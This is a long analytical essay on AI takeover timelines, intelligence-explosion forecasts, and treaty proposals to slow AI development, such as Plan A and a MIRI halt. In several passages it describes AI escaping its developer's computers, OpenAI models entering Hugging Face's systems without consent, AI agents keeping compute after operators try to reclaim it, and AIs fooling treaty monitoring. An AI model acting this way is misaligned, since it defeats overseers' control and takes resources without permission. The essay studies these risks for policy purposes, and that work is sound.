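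Hardening can still help somewhat against AI that is misaligned but not yet superintelligent. It could make it harder for such a system to escape from its developer's computers, or for a careless rival to steal a leading developer's model. Carlsmith counts this as a way to extend the "sweet spot", in which AI is strong enough to transform safety research but too weak to take over. But the level of security needed is rising fast. The best-performing models in AISI's tests could defeat small, weakly defended networks in April 2026 and deliberately hardened ones by December. A developer relying on security to contain its AI would have to improve that security at least as fast as new models get better at breaking it.

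## How long would the period last if nobody slows AI down?

Automated alignment research and stronger defences both take time. If nobody slows AI down, the time available depends on three clocks:

- The start date is when the danger begins. Forecasters usually tie it to a milestone, such as the arrival of AI that can replace human AI researchers.
- The transit time, S, is how long AI takes to pass from useful to uncontrollable. During this time it is in Carlsmith's "sweet spot".
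- The lead, L, is how long the leading developer stays ahead of the next one.

Suppose AI takes six months at full speed to go from useful to uncontrollable, and the nearest rival is four months behind. A leader that never slows down can use AI for safety work for six months. A leader that stops just short of uncontrollable AI can continue that work until its rival builds it, ten months after the leader's AI became useful. In general, if going from useful to uncontrollable takes S months at full speed and the lead is L months, the leader has S months if it never slows down and at most S + L if it uses its whole lead. If S were one month and the lead were still four, the lead would provide four of the five months.

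People often talk about AI "timelines" without saying which event they mean. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes the time until AI has some ability from the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The two events could be months or decades apart.

### How AI could speed up AI research

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", the runaway version of Carlsmith's capability loop. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes disagreement over whether this has begun. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in the way AI companies now work. Others compare AI assistants to modern programming languages, which also made programmers faster.

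The loop starts when researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the compute. Their company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or train a smarter one, and this stronger workforce finds the next improvement sooner.

Two things limit how fast AI can improve. New ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and adding more AI researchers doesn't provide more chips.

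Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes d times as much research as the one before, and after each doubling the company does u times as much research per month. Each doubling then takes d/u times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if d/u is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and d is 1.5. If research depends only on the number of AI researchers, u is 2, and the next three doublings take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If research depends equally on researchers and experiments, a company has to double both to double its output. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling only the researchers produces about 1.41 (√2) times as much research, so u is 1.41. The next two doublings then take 12.7 and 13.5 months, and there is no explosion. Smarter AI researchers or more chips would raise u.

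AI could also improve chip technology and help produce more chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes these as two feedback loops in addition to the one in software. Both would ease the shortage of compute, but chip factories take years to build, so software could accelerate first.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to an economy with many kinds of research. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth could therefore become explosive even if the feedback loop in AI software is too weak to cause this on its own.

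### How far software alone could go

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, software could become between a million (10^6) and ten quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient before reaching its limits. Effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it, has recently risen about tenfold a year. Forethought therefore counts each factor of ten as a year of progress, which gives 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

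How long that takes depends on whether the pace keeps rising. At a steady twice the recent pace, six years' worth of progress takes three years. If the pace starts at twice the recent rate and doubles after every year's worth of progress, it takes

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 63/64 of a year.

Sixteen years' worth of progress would then take less than six days longer. No company could sustain this pace, because training a model takes time, but the calculation shows how accelerating progress can shorten the period from years to months.

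Forethought ran its model many times with randomly chosen values for three uncertain quantities. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, its author said the estimate of the limits came from interviewing people about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, and called such figures "especially speculative". The author also conceded that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed for, which makes a very dramatic explosion more likely than the simulations indicated.

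### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has looked for signs of this loop at Anthropic. Its staff spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

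Researchers may be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three stages:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If each normally provides half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally provides two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.
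2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to multiply labour by about 10.

Anthropic's employees informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra compares this to a researcher getting ten days of work done every day, which is more useful than having ten colleagues. But the result is sensitive to the second stage. If labour counted for a third of research progress instead of half, labour would have to increase 8 to 27 times, the cube of the speedup in progress.

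Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in its latest view.

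The published measurement also depends on which models it includes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous summary, Anthropic's scores are rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

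A deeper problem is that tests favour tasks with clear answers. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such tests may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, or show whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of real work inside the company in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In these records, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so this doesn't contradict METR's result, but it is a good reason not to extend that result to messier work.

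### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts within a week of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of an intelligence explosion. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI.

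They reached this forecast by several methods:

| Method | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
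| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and a mistake in that data could move all the dates together. The earliest date also moves later if the model has to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

Forecasts have changed quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change, and even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. After METR's report, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A forecast that moved three years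 in three months could easily move back, although the errors in 2026 mostly came from expecting too little progress.

The transit could follow almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be less than a year after the first superhuman AI researcher. In Gan's scenario, AI reaches the same level 18 months after software engineering is fully automated.

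Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He still rejects any plan that depends on the decisive events coming after 2027, as well as any plan with no fallback if they do.

### How long the leader stays ahead

Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading model. Among released models, the leader's nearest rival must therefore be no more than about three months behind. A company may be further ahead with models it hasn't released.

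If progress accelerates, a three-month lead could also become a much larger advantage. A company moving at four times the old pace would make a year's progress in three months. It could then go from useful to uncontrollable AI before its rival has useful AI at all, so it would have something to gain by using its lead to slow down.

Theft could remove that option. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano worries that if a company holds back a powerful system for safety reasons, the system or the techniques for building it may leak or be stolen. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. On the arithmetic above, a theft on the first day cuts L to zero, leaving the cautious developer with no more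 time than a reckless one.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sets out what people might do with different amounts of time in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He orders the plans by how much political will they need. Two of them end in a handoff, in which people give AI systems authority over building their successors and judging whether those successors are safe, as well as the work itself.

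| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend its lead on alignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
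| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Use limited compute to get safety research out of AI and prepare a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These figures rest on his judgement about how well each plan would work, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

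These risk figures also don't measure the value of time alone. A world in which governments agree to spend ten years on safety would probably have better security and more careful companies too. If a company in Plan E got ten more years but nothing else changed, its risk might stay well above 7%.

Without a slowdown, only Plans D and E are available. Plan C becomes possible if the leading developer is willing to use its lead, and a three-month lead is near the bottom of the range Greenblatt had in mind. He nevertheless thinks people should work mainly on C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' leaders and staff. That makes sense if A and B are much safer but unlikely to get enough political support.

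Even the better plans carry risks that people would not accept from any other technology. Shlegeris once gave a talk on a plan he thought left a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He later called the plan unacceptable and said he had lost sight of how terrible such odds are. His estimate had once been far higher, and he often argued with more pessimistic people, so 10–20% had come to feel low. Conversations with Greenblatt and Beth Barnes helped him see the mistake. If a takeover killed everyone, a 10% chance of one would mean about 800 million expected deaths, and Plan A's 7% chance would mean more than 500 million.

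### The case that there is no acute period

All five plans assume that a fairly short period of years will decide how things turn out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt this, even though they think AI will transform society. They expect people and organisations to adapt much more slowly than AI improves, and they think adaptation will set the pace of AI's effects.

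*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) begins its argument with the difference between having an invention and using it. An AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials would still take years, and doctors would then have to learn when to prescribe it. Other organisations also have to retrain staff, rewrite rules and find out which mistakes the new system makes. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative but which it still counts as "normal".

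On this view, even a sudden jump in capability would affect the world gradually, so people would have many chances to notice and correct problems, and no single date would separate danger from safety. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the idea that superintelligence would overcome every such bottleneck as technological determinism. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are founding an organisation to study it, but they don't assume that it would lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

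Their remedy has no end condition. They want to reform institutions and build many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Most of this work would be useful even if no crisis came, whereas emergency measures would be harder to justify in that case, particularly any that give one company or government control over AI.

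Some of the evidence supports those who expect slower progress. Naam's figures suggest that AI's performance on real work is improving more slowly than its test scores, and Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

But institutions can slow AI down only where it needs their cooperation. A hospital can decide when to adopt an AI system, but OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's computers without its agreement. AI research may face fewer delays than any other kind of work, because the companies that do it are eager to automate it. Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves, as the maintainers of open-source software were when Mythos Preview found flaws in their software. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for AI's economic benefits and weakest for an AI that takes what it needs without permission. Even such an AI might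 need factories, power stations and people to run them, and replacing them would take time.

Christiano thinks the danger is much closer. In lectures in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He would put the odds at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

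He has no quantitative model behind these numbers, and they have risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down.

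BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's claim that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. He expects similar gains in AI research, although he accepts that it is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute. He also cites a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now manages about 40%. These jobs are closer to ordinary work than most tests are, so the result counts against the idea that AI is improving only at narrow puzzles.

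A repeat of METR's study in late 2027 would be more informative than another benchmark record, since both sides of the disagreement expect AI to keep improving quickly. If Anthropic's pace had risen from twice the old rate to four or five times, AI would be speeding up progress more than diminishing returns were slowing it. If the pace were still about double despite much better AI, the feedback loop would be weak, and Christiano's dates would look too early.

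A faster pace alone wouldn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, because their claim is about what happens outside the AI companies. A better test is the delay between AI taking over AI research and large effects in the rest of the world. If a company had such AI for a year or two while its new drugs waited for trials and its customers were still rewriting their procedures, institutions would be setting the pace. They would no longer be doing so if AI agents began to acquire computing power or money and kept it after their operators tried to take it back. Governments would have to act on small cases of this kind, because stronger evidence might come only from a takeover.

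## Would an agreement to slow down buy useful time?

If nobody slows AI down, people may have only months in which AI is good enough to transform safety research and still weak enough to control. Governments could agree to extend that period, and the most detailed proposals begin with a deal between the United States and China. The proposals differ most over what should happen during the delay. Some would let AI keep improving under supervision so that it can help solve alignment, while others would stop it from improving until people know how to continue safely.

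### Ten years, twenty years or as long as it takes

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could resume safely, perhaps for decades.

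*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, asks for a 20-year halt. It is easier to tell when 20 years have passed than whether MIRI's condition holds, which governments might argue about for years. But the danger could be just as high at the end of the halt as at the start.

In a 2026 paper on when to pause, Nick Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive now. During a long delay, many of them would die of old age or of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

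*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a far more detailed, year-by-year scenario in which the US government makes good decisions and other countries follow their own interests. In this scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The paper also sketches some alternatives, including a global halt called Plan S, for "shut it all down".

*AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) lists Ryan Greenblatt among its six authors, and its plans are lettered like his earlier Plans A to E. But its Plan A is a particular deal, whereas his stood for a level of political will.

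| Proposal | Length | What people may do meanwhile | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040's Plan A | About 10 years | Build data centres and train better AI, up to a shared limit | People are confident that they have solved alignment |
| AI 2040's Plan S | Several years, or decades | Use existing AI and plan what to do next | Governments agree on a safe way to continue |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Perhaps decades | Use existing AI | Development can resume safely |
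| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | Use AI that falls short of superintelligence | The 20 years are over |

### How Plan A would work

Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a fuller account in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In outline, the deal has six stages:

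1. Count the chips. Both governments declare their AI chips, trace others through sales records, and send inspectors to the few factories that make new ones. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.
2. Pause. Companies stop training new models while the governments negotiate.
3. Move the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. Some of these only serve customers, and their work stays private. Slow connections between the chips make them very inefficient for training. The rest do research and publish everything they do.
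4. Resume training in the early 2030s, below a limit on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. Most of the progress comes from adding compute, and regulators ban the most dangerous research.
5. Pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Guards and other AIs watch huge numbers of these systems while they work on alignment.
6. Transfer some authority to AI around 2040, if people are then certain that it is aligned, and go on to superintelligence.

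If alignment is still unsolved, the second pause can continue indefinitely. The 2040 in the title is therefore an estimate rather than a deadline.

The publishing rule, which the scenario calls total research transparency, is meant to let outside scientists look for dangerous practices and governments see whether anyone is breaking the deal. It would also help companies that fell behind catch up, so power would be less likely to end up with one company or country. Companies would have less reason to pay for new algorithms if rivals could read about them the next day. That counts as an advantage in the scenario, where the aim is for algorithms to improve slowly.

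They prefer progress through compute because data centres are harder to hide or steal than algorithms, which a spy can copy onto a memory stick. More compute also lets companies use large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read. Without it, companies might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't understand.

Plan A gives people time to prevent a takeover by AI, but for most of them it would hardly feel like a slowdown. In the scenario, the economy eventually doubles every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers". By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizen's dividend" supports everyone else. They depend on a government that no longer needs their work, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warned about.

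### The chips that inspectors miss

Either country might hide chips and run a secret project. The AI Futures Project imagines one with the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. In its scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research. The secret project would therefore have about 1/200 of the world's AI research compute.

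Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a tenfold cut in compute might make AI research about three times slower. At that rate, a 200-fold cut would make it about 12.5 times slower (200 is about 10^2.3, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5). A project that would take one year with all the world's research compute would take more than twelve years in secret with 1/200 of it.

That is reassuring for a ten-year deal, but much less so for a thirty-year one. The estimate also assumes the secret project gets no help. If the project could use published research to make its software ten times more efficient, it would progress as though it had ten times as many chips, and the twelve years would shrink to about four. The authors expect some ideas to leak this way, which is another reason they want algorithms to improve slowly.

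In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo makes the good point that people who think a small secret project could reach superintelligence in a couple of years should be even more frightened of the present situation. If 1/200 of the compute is enough for a quick intelligence explosion, the largest companies could have one within months.

### Why not simply stop?

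Plan A raises the concern that a treaty won't last. Astral Codex Ten gives two precedents. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but Russia and the United States stopped cooperating on them in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting twenty and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. If it collapses after AI and alignment research have both stood still, the race starts again roughly where it stopped. One proposal is therefore to use the first ten years to get as much safety research as possible out of better AI.

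Waiting has other drawbacks. Secret projects get more time, and chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous AI might eventually need no more computing power than a university has. Inspectors couldn't find every group of computers that size. Meanwhile, people would still face the risk of nuclear war and engineered diseases without the help advanced AI might give.

Advocates of a halt reply that advancing is the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the Plan A scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He still doubts it would work, because he expects people and AI together to settle on wrong answers about alignment, much as Wentworth expects them to accept slop. Soares thinks the honest answer would probably be to stop using modern methods altogether, and that people would be unlikely to listen.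 But he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors called Plan S a serious proposal and said it might even be better. The choice depends mainly on whether training more capable AI early on would make people safer and on how long a deal would last, since someone who expects a treaty to hold for fifty years has little reason to take risks in the first ten.

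People would also need something useful to do during a halt. Some supporters want to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, and leave alignment to them. One author replied that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years, and that cleverer people might build superintelligence faster. Another commenter hoped that the world would become more peaceful by itself, citing how friendly France and Germany have become since 1926, although that period included the Second World War.

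### Cutting the chip supply

The same commenter had a better answer to the problem of collapsing treaties. Governments could destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories depend on, and break up the teams who know how to build the machines. The commenter estimated that if the deal then collapsed, it would take 10–20 years to rebuild the industry and train the most advanced AI again. Even a ten-year deal would therefore delay the next race by 20–30 years, and governments would have time to negotiate another deal before it began.

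China's experience suggests that rebuilding would be slow. The most advanced factories need machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Another commenter wrote that China had been trying to build its own since about 2019. Former ASML engineers reportedly finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Even with their help, that would take about nine years. Countries rebuilding an industry they once had might be quicker, especially if they had kept the designs.

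One author agreed that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with secret projects. A country gains little from 100,000 hidden chips while everyone else has enormous data centres, but those chips might run the best AI in the world if nobody else has any.

The commenter thought this danger was small. Chips may wear out after about five years, and a secret project would have nowhere to buy new ones. Spies would probably discover it, and governments that had blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. Even if the project built a very capable AI, the AI would have few robots and data centres to take over, whereas under Plan A it would have plenty.

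Advocates of a halt have the stronger case on this point, provided that governments really would destroy the industry. A halt that only stops training is much weaker. Another reader observed that if chip factories kept growing and chips kept improving during such a halt, the eventual race would be far faster than one that started today. That could leave people in more danger than no halt at all.

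### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson makes the same objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then studies the fire from huge buildings made of dry wood. If the fire gets in, it will burn through the city much faster than it would have before. The wood stands for compute, which keeps growing while the deal holds back software.

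The scenario's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the explosion would have taken a time T in 2030, and compute has since gone through n tenfold rises, it now takes

T / 5^n.

A 100-fold increase is two tenfold rises, each of which makes the explosion five times faster, so it becomes 25 times faster. By 2040 there have been four tenfold rises, and the explosion is 625 times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure, about three times faster for each tenfold rise. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

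| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length if each tenfold rise makes it 5 times faster | Length if each tenfold rise makes it 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times as much | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The 2040 figures are hard to take literally. If an important experiment takes a week, nobody can have the result after 14 hours, however many chips they own. But the table also leaves out the progress AI would make under the deal, which would put it closer to superintelligence when the race began. Kokotajlo himself has said that a year might shrink to about a month by 2033. A month is too short for most of the safety work the plan is meant to allow.

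Software adds to the problem. Companies would have to publish new techniques, and regulators would ban the dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned techniques at once. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try to build superintelligence. Each might fear that another would succeed within a week, and decide to go first.

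How much Davidson's objection matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds. If the risk is 50% without a deal and 90% after a collapse, Plan A reduces the overall risk as long as the deal has at least a 47% chance of holding. If those risks are only 10% and 50%, the deal needs an 89% chance of holding. The objection should therefore worry moderate optimists more than pessimists, who already expect disaster and so have little to lose from a faster one.

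### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to limit how much new compute either country would have if the deal broke down. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada for the same reason. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before the deal. Kokotajlo wants this to happen with as little bloodshed as possible. A Chinese missile attack on data centres in Virginia, by contrast, could easily start a world war.

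The idea resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed as a form of deterrence. In their version, a country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Plan A goes further by having each country make its own data centres easy to destroy.

Davidson doubts that such an agreement would work. The other side would first have to notice the cheating within hours, since the whole intelligence explosion might take only a few days. Kokotajlo answers that research data centres would publish their activity in real time, so companies and governments everywhere could spot a problem almost at once. But a cheat could have millions of expert AIs looking for ways to fool the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training all AI to refuse that kind of work.

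The other side would then have to act just as quickly. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the codes, send troops to defend its data centres, and copy its best AI to another site before the attack. Davidson would ban each country's forces from going near its own data centres, but this gets difficult with more than two powers. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

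He worries most about whether a government would choose to destroy a violator's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. Under a slowdown agreement, the same fear of retaliation protects the country that cheats. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own.

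China would also be worse placed in the race that followed. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Both also keep some chips in storage, out of each other's reach, and China has 8% of those while the United States has 80%. If China carried out its threat, its compute would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

Carrying out the threat would also require more destruction over time. Destroying data centres isn't enough if the cheat can quickly build more, so the chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too. By the late 2030s those would make up most of the economy, so the threat would be hardest to believe when there was the most compute to destroy.

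Davidson's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also the person who might recognise a false alarm. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, already worries that exposed data centres would tempt countries to strike first for fear of losing their own, and automatic destruction would make that fear more reasonable.

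*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes Davidson's criticism as constructive. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that mutual destruction is a fail-safe, and that Plan A could go ahead without it at greater risk. In a supplement to the scenario, Larsen concludes that building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both inspections and mutual destruction are reliable. This is a fair reply, but it concedes a lot, because Davidson gives good reasons to doubt that mutual destruction is reliable.

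### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, but leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, nobody would have thousands of times more compute than at the start.

This has two main drawbacks. First, with less compute, companies that wanted their AI to reason in readable words would have to use less capable AI. To make further progress, they would probably need neuralese sooner, with weaker AI to help them make it safe. Davidson calls this "a big deal", although he thinks people will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Second, software leaks more easily than hardware. Better security would help, as would algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, which a secret project wouldn't have.

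He isn't sure which approach is safer, but his best argument is that a mistaken freeze on hardware would be easier to correct than a mistaken build-up. A government can always allow more data centres later, although building them takes time, whereas reversing a huge build-up would mean destroying some of the most valuable property in the world. It makes sense to begin with a freeze because it leaves both options open, particularly while nobody knows whether mutual destruction would work.

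Hardware may also be easier to regulate than algorithms. One commenter on the scenario imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI "smoother to use". Academics suspect that the AI has also become more capable, but European and American companies have copied the method by the time American regulators raise the matter. Months later, a test suggests that the method may make AI more likely to scheme, and the president has to decide whether that is worth a confrontation. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, but trusted them to keep track of factories and chips.

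A freeze on hardware wouldn't stop progress by itself. On Cotra's figures, software normally provides between half and two-thirds of the growth in AI's capability. Software progress could continue at first, but would probably slow as researchers ran short of compute for experiments. Another commenter thought tight limits on compute could buy 15–30 years in many cases. That seems optimistic if the freeze begins after AI can do most of the research.

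### Getting governments to agree

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5–20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo gives it roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

China has a reason to sign, since it is behind and the deal would let it catch up. That also makes it hard to win support for the deal in Washington. Davidson fears that if the deal broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race, which could leave a single dictator ruling the whole world. But he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

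Kokotajlo now regrets that hardly anything important happens in the scenario until the two countries reach a deal. He would rather have the United States regulate its own companies first. It might, for example, require them to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, whereas about half may go to research now. He guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25–50%. Chinese companies get many of their ideas from American ones, so they would probably slow down too. The rule would be fairly easy to enforce and would make AI cheaper for customers. It would gain far less time than Plan A, but it wouldn't need China's consent.

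Many critics object to making sacrifices for any delay. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A resembles central planning and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that Plan A would allow ten more years of trial and error than a race would. This argument will convince only people who expect superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is many decades away, companies would have those ten years anyway, and the restrictions would achieve little.

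Mowshowitz reports a compromise suggested by Vitalik Buterin, who says he doesn't know which of these worlds he is living in. The two sides could agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown seriously if enough of them appeared by a certain date. People who expect no crisis could accept this because they would expect never to have to slow down. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since AI developers have already crossed many red lines that people once thought obvious. The warning signs might also come too late, because a government that waited for 25% unemployment would then need another year or two to get the inspection equipment ready.

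## What could bring the period to an end?

Any slowdown needs a condition for ending as well as one for starting. Plan A ends when people are confident that they have solved alignment, but somebody would still control the aligned AI, and somebody else could still build a dangerous one. Stephen Casper's 2022 post *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* sets out what else would have to be true for the danger from transformative AI (TAI) to stay low.

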